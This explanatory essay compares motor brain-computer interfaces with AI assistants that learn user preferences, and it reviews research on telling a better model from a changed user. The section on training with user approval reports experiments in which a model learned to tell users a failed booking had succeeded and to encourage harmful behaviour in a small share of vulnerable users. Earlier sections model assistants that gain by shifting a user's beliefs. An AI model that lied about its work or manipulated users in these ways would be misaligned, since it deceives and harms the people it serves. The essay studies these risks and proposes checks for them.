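Suppose a news assistant predicts each day whether its user will read a short article or a long one. Half the days are workdays. At first the user picks a short article on 90% of workdays and a long one on 90% of days off. The assistant always predicts a short article, so it is right half the time. Six months later it is right 90% of the time.

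The assistant may have learned the difference between workdays and days off while the user stayed the same. Or it may still predict a short article every day, and the user, who always sees short articles at the top of the list, now picks one on 90% of all days.

| | Better model | Changed person |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first month | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after six months | 90% | 90% |
| Share of long articles after six months | 50% | 10% |
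| Today's model applied to the first month's choices | 90% | 50% |

A developer who tracks only accuracy can't tell these cases apart. The test in the last row can distinguish them by checking the model against the user's old choices, much like applying two decoders to the same neural signals. A model that has improved also explains the old choices, whereas a model that the user has moved towards does not. The test needs choices from before the assistant had much influence, and it doesn't show why the user changed, which could be for an unrelated reason such as a busier job.

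### Where the comparison holds

| Question | Motor interface | Assistant that learns preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know the goal independently? | Yes, when the screen sets the target | Rarely |
| When does the user see an error? | Usually within a fraction of a second | Sometimes after weeks, or never |
| Do both sides share a cost? | Mostly, since both try to reduce cursor error | Not if developers train it on clicks or ratings |
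| What changes in the user? | How they produce a command | Possibly what they want |

During calibration, researchers can check a decoder against the target on the screen. Nobody has a comparable record of what a person wants from a news feed or a career, and an assistant may have influenced even the person's own account of it. Assistants therefore share two problems with decoders that lack known targets, self-confirming labels and accumulating errors. The success of target inference transfers less well, because it depended on users who kept steering towards a fixed icon.

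In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues set up a case where they did know the goal. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game, in which each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared short clips of play.

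An algorithm needs a model of how people make such comparisons. In one model, people add up the points within each clip, and in another they judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. Suppose clip A shows three moves and two coins, for −1 point, and clip B shows three moves and no coins, for −3, but ends six moves closer to the destination. The first model predicts a preference for A, while the second predicts a preference for B, because the six extra moves A still needs will leave it 4 points behind.

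In one experiment, researchers trained ten people to judge clips of play by adding up points and ten to judge them by comparison with the best possible play, while another ten had no such training. Both kinds of training made people's answers fit the corresponding model better. But when the algorithm inferred the scoring rules from those answers, only the people trained to compare clips with the best possible play gave it more useful data than the untrained group. The people trained to add up points also conformed to the algorithm's model, but their data led to comparatively poor play.

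Delay makes errors harder to correct. A cursor user can respond to an error immediately, but NS, whose finger decoder gave delayed feedback, did not improve her signals. People are probably also poor at correcting an assistant whose mistakes only become apparent weeks later, and someone who takes bad advice about a job may never find out how the alternative would have turned out.

The steering experiments are most relevant to whether the person and the machine share a cost. Chasnov's machine moved people to its own optimum without estimating what they wanted, while a similar algorithm with a shared cost found the person's optimum. Researchers formalise the shared case as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows the preferences behind it. The assistant then gains no reward by steering the person away from what they want, but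 their preferences may still be hard to learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows those preferences to change from round to round, but also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in an adaptive version of the game.

The motor record provides the least evidence about changes in what people want. Experimenters nearly always assigned the goal, so users could change only how they pursued it. The nearest exception is the study in which a robot persuaded people to clear the other bottle first, but that choice had no consequences outside the laboratory.

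### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's state of mind determines how they score each action, and the assistant's actions can change that state of mind.

Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob would give this a score of −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he gives it 100 each time. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps earns a total of

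−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

An assistant that plans three or more steps ahead and adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Other ways of choosing whose scores count lead to different behaviour:

| Whose scores count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Shows them even if it plans only one step ahead |
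| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he is already a believer, keeps him one |
| Those of every version of Bob | Does nothing |

The last rule allows only actions that every version of Bob would accept over doing nothing, and in this example there are none. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all, and each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Planning over shorter periods does not solve the problem. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

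They also point out that influence that seems desirable, such as a teacher getting a reluctant pupil to love mathematics, could produce the same pattern of scores as Bob's assistant. The formal model can show that an assistant has an incentive to change someone, but deciding whether the change is legitimate takes a separate moral judgement.

In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stronger anchoring to people's past preferences also made the population worse off. An assistant that always recommends what someone liked at 20 may keep them from the experiences that would have changed their mind. The paper suggests that faster updating could partly offset this, but the decoder experiments are a reason for caution, since fast updates made tracking worse and frequent refitting left users with less to learn.

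*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting an assistant's influence on preferences rather than banning it. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the assistant with how they would develop under a reference, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. It then caps both the total difference and the change per step. The total cap matters because a limit of one percentage point a week alone would still allow a shift of 52 points in a year. The choice of reference matters just as much and is also a moral judgement.

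### Training on users' approval

Developers can train a language model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of doing so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the Llama model on the ratings, then repeated the process.

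In one setting, the model used a booking tool that returned an error the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support with a problem such as a temptation to use drugs, and the model learned to encourage the harmful behavior in users who rewarded it for doing so.

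In a later experiment, only 2% of these users were exploitable, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample can easily miss this kind of problem. If an evaluator checks 100 users, there is a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none of them belongs to the 2%.

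The countermeasures worked only partly. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from safety datasets improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, but harmful behaviour persisted in the support conversations. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement) and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. Larger models of the same period, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

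All the users in these experiments were simulated, and their habits mostly stayed the same while the model learned to exploit them. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can reward, but not that people change in response.

Some evidence suggests that real approval has the same weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation could weaken a user's own judgement, such as the chatbot endorsing a belief that others were persecuting the user, or writing personal messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement, so a satisfaction score would be a poor way to find such conversations.

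### Changes in real users

Randomised trials provide the most direct evidence that assistants change people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

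Most of this gap came from the conversations with strangers. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already preferred one, so their preference hardly moved. Among the people assigned to a stranger, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The experiment is strong evidence that a short conversation can change what people choose next, but weaker evidence that talking to an AI draws people in.

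For a longer study, the same team and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the study compares conversation topics and cannot show how preferences would have changed without ChatGPT.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with an AI that affirmed their views, others with a neutral or a challenging one, and a control group used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming AI became 0.37 points more inclined, on a seven-point scale, to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against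 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

These effects are small and self-reported, but they bear on the problem of telling a better model from changed people. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not build up knowledge of its users, but people still felt more understood as the weeks went by, especially with the affirming AI. A company whose assistant did learn about its users would see the same rise and could easily credit its personalisation for it.

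When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming AI. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Assistance can also reduce what people do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Those with AI help did better at first, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and gave up more often. This resembles slacking with therapy robots, except that persistence also fell after the help ended.

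### Helping without naming a goal

An assistant could avoid guessing goals by trying to increase what the person is able to do. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the assistant maximises the person's empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes their actions can bring about. Empowerment is related to the mutual-information score that Reddy and colleagues used to judge interfaces.

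The first simulation surrounded a person with heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the real goal was among them, but only 55% of the time if it was not. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither of them moved again. The empowering assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 with correct goal inference.

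Twenty people played Lunar Lander with an assistant that learned as they played. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the assistant's training included a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time when it did not. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant kept the spacecraft hovering instead of letting it land, because a hovering craft can still go anywhere, which the objective rewards.

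An assistant that maximises empowerment must still learn from behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calculates empowerment from the actions a person currently takes, since the assistant cannot observe the ones they might take. Suppose a room has three open doors and the person uses two of them equally often, so their choices carry 1 bit. Opening a fourth door raises the most their choices could carry from 1.58 to 2 bits, but if they never use it, the calculated value stays at 1 bit. An assistant using this measure therefore has little reason to reopen options that the person has stopped using. The method did well in a simulated kitchen, but no real people tested it. The paper also warns that the method can conflict with goals that limit a person's later options, such as having a child.

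*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of the code and then stop. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 to the next four pieces of code, the combined probability after each is 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to the comparison assistant, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. However, a programmer who gradually adopts the model's style becomes easier to predict, so the assistant will write more and leave the programmer fewer decisions.

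Extending one person's options can also restrict someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helping one simulated user reduced a bystander's control in 27–96% of the generated environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

### Why the analogy may be weak

There is a good case that little of what we know about motor interfaces applies to assistants. A BCI user has one narrow, noisy channel and can't argue with the decoder, whereas a chatbot user can explain what they meant, ask for reasons, consult a friend or stop using the chatbot. The models of co-adaptation rely on quantities such as the weights in D and the strength of a muscle signal, which have no obvious equivalent in a conversation. An engineer therefore cannot apply the best update rate for a muscle decoder to a chatbot.

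The motor studies also could not detect the effect that matters most, an assistant changing what people want, because they assigned people their goals. People's preferences change all the time as they read, talk and grow older, and a model in which users adapt to a decoder while their goal stays fixed cannot distinguish learning from manipulation. Some chatbot trials now have more than a thousand users, whereas most of the motor evidence comes from a few monkeys or fewer than 25 people. Those trials are the better place to start for anyone who wants to know how chatbots affect their users.

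This argument is convincing about the size of the effects and about changes in what people want, but less so about measurement. Whenever a system trains on behaviour it has already influenced, whether muscle contractions or clicks, it is hard to tell a better model from a changed user. Motor interfaces are a good place to develop tests that distinguish the two because researchers know the decoder exactly and can set the goal. A test that fails there is unlikely to work on a chatbot, although one that succeeds there might still fail on a chatbot.

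### Checks that developers could use

Developers could stop updating an assistant for a few weeks while people continue to use it, as Ganguly and Carmena did with their decoder. If its predictions keep improving, the users or their circumstances must have changed. Ibrahim's trial shows that this check can be informative. But the assistant still influences its users after updates stop, so the check does not show what they would have been like without it. The check also misses any change that finished before updates stopped.

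Testing people without the assistant reveals lost skill or persistence, as in Liu's trials. As in shared autonomy, people should take the test as soon as the assistant is removed and again after some practice alone. The test can miss a change in what people want. Someone might choose articles quickly and confidently without the assistant but still choose only the kind it taught them to read.

The news assistant could run the equivalent of Waggoner's probes by listing articles in random order on one day in ten. If the user who now reads short articles 90% of the time picks them only half the time on those days, the order of the list was producing the higher share. If they still pick them 90% of the time, they have a new habit or taste. Repeating the probes over months would show when the change happened, and a randomly chosen group without the assistant would help show whether the assistant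 caused it.

Probes give only a rough estimate for any one user. Six months contain about 18 probe days, which leaves a standard error of about 12 percentage points when the true share is 50%. With that error, a developer could distinguish 50% from 90%, but not from 60%. Pooling thousands of users gives a precise average, but the average can hide a harmful effect on the 2% of users that Williams's model learned to target. Developers would also need to look at the users whose behaviour changed most.

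An assistant could measure people's effort separately from their success. Where a therapy robot measures force, the assistant could record how long people look at a suggestion, how often they edit it, and whether they reject one deliberately chosen not to match their request. Someone who accepts mismatched suggestions as readily as good ones has stopped checking, even if the results usually look fine. As with a prosthesis, a drop in effort need not be a problem by itself, but it becomes a concern when the person also stops noticing errors or wanted to keep the skill.
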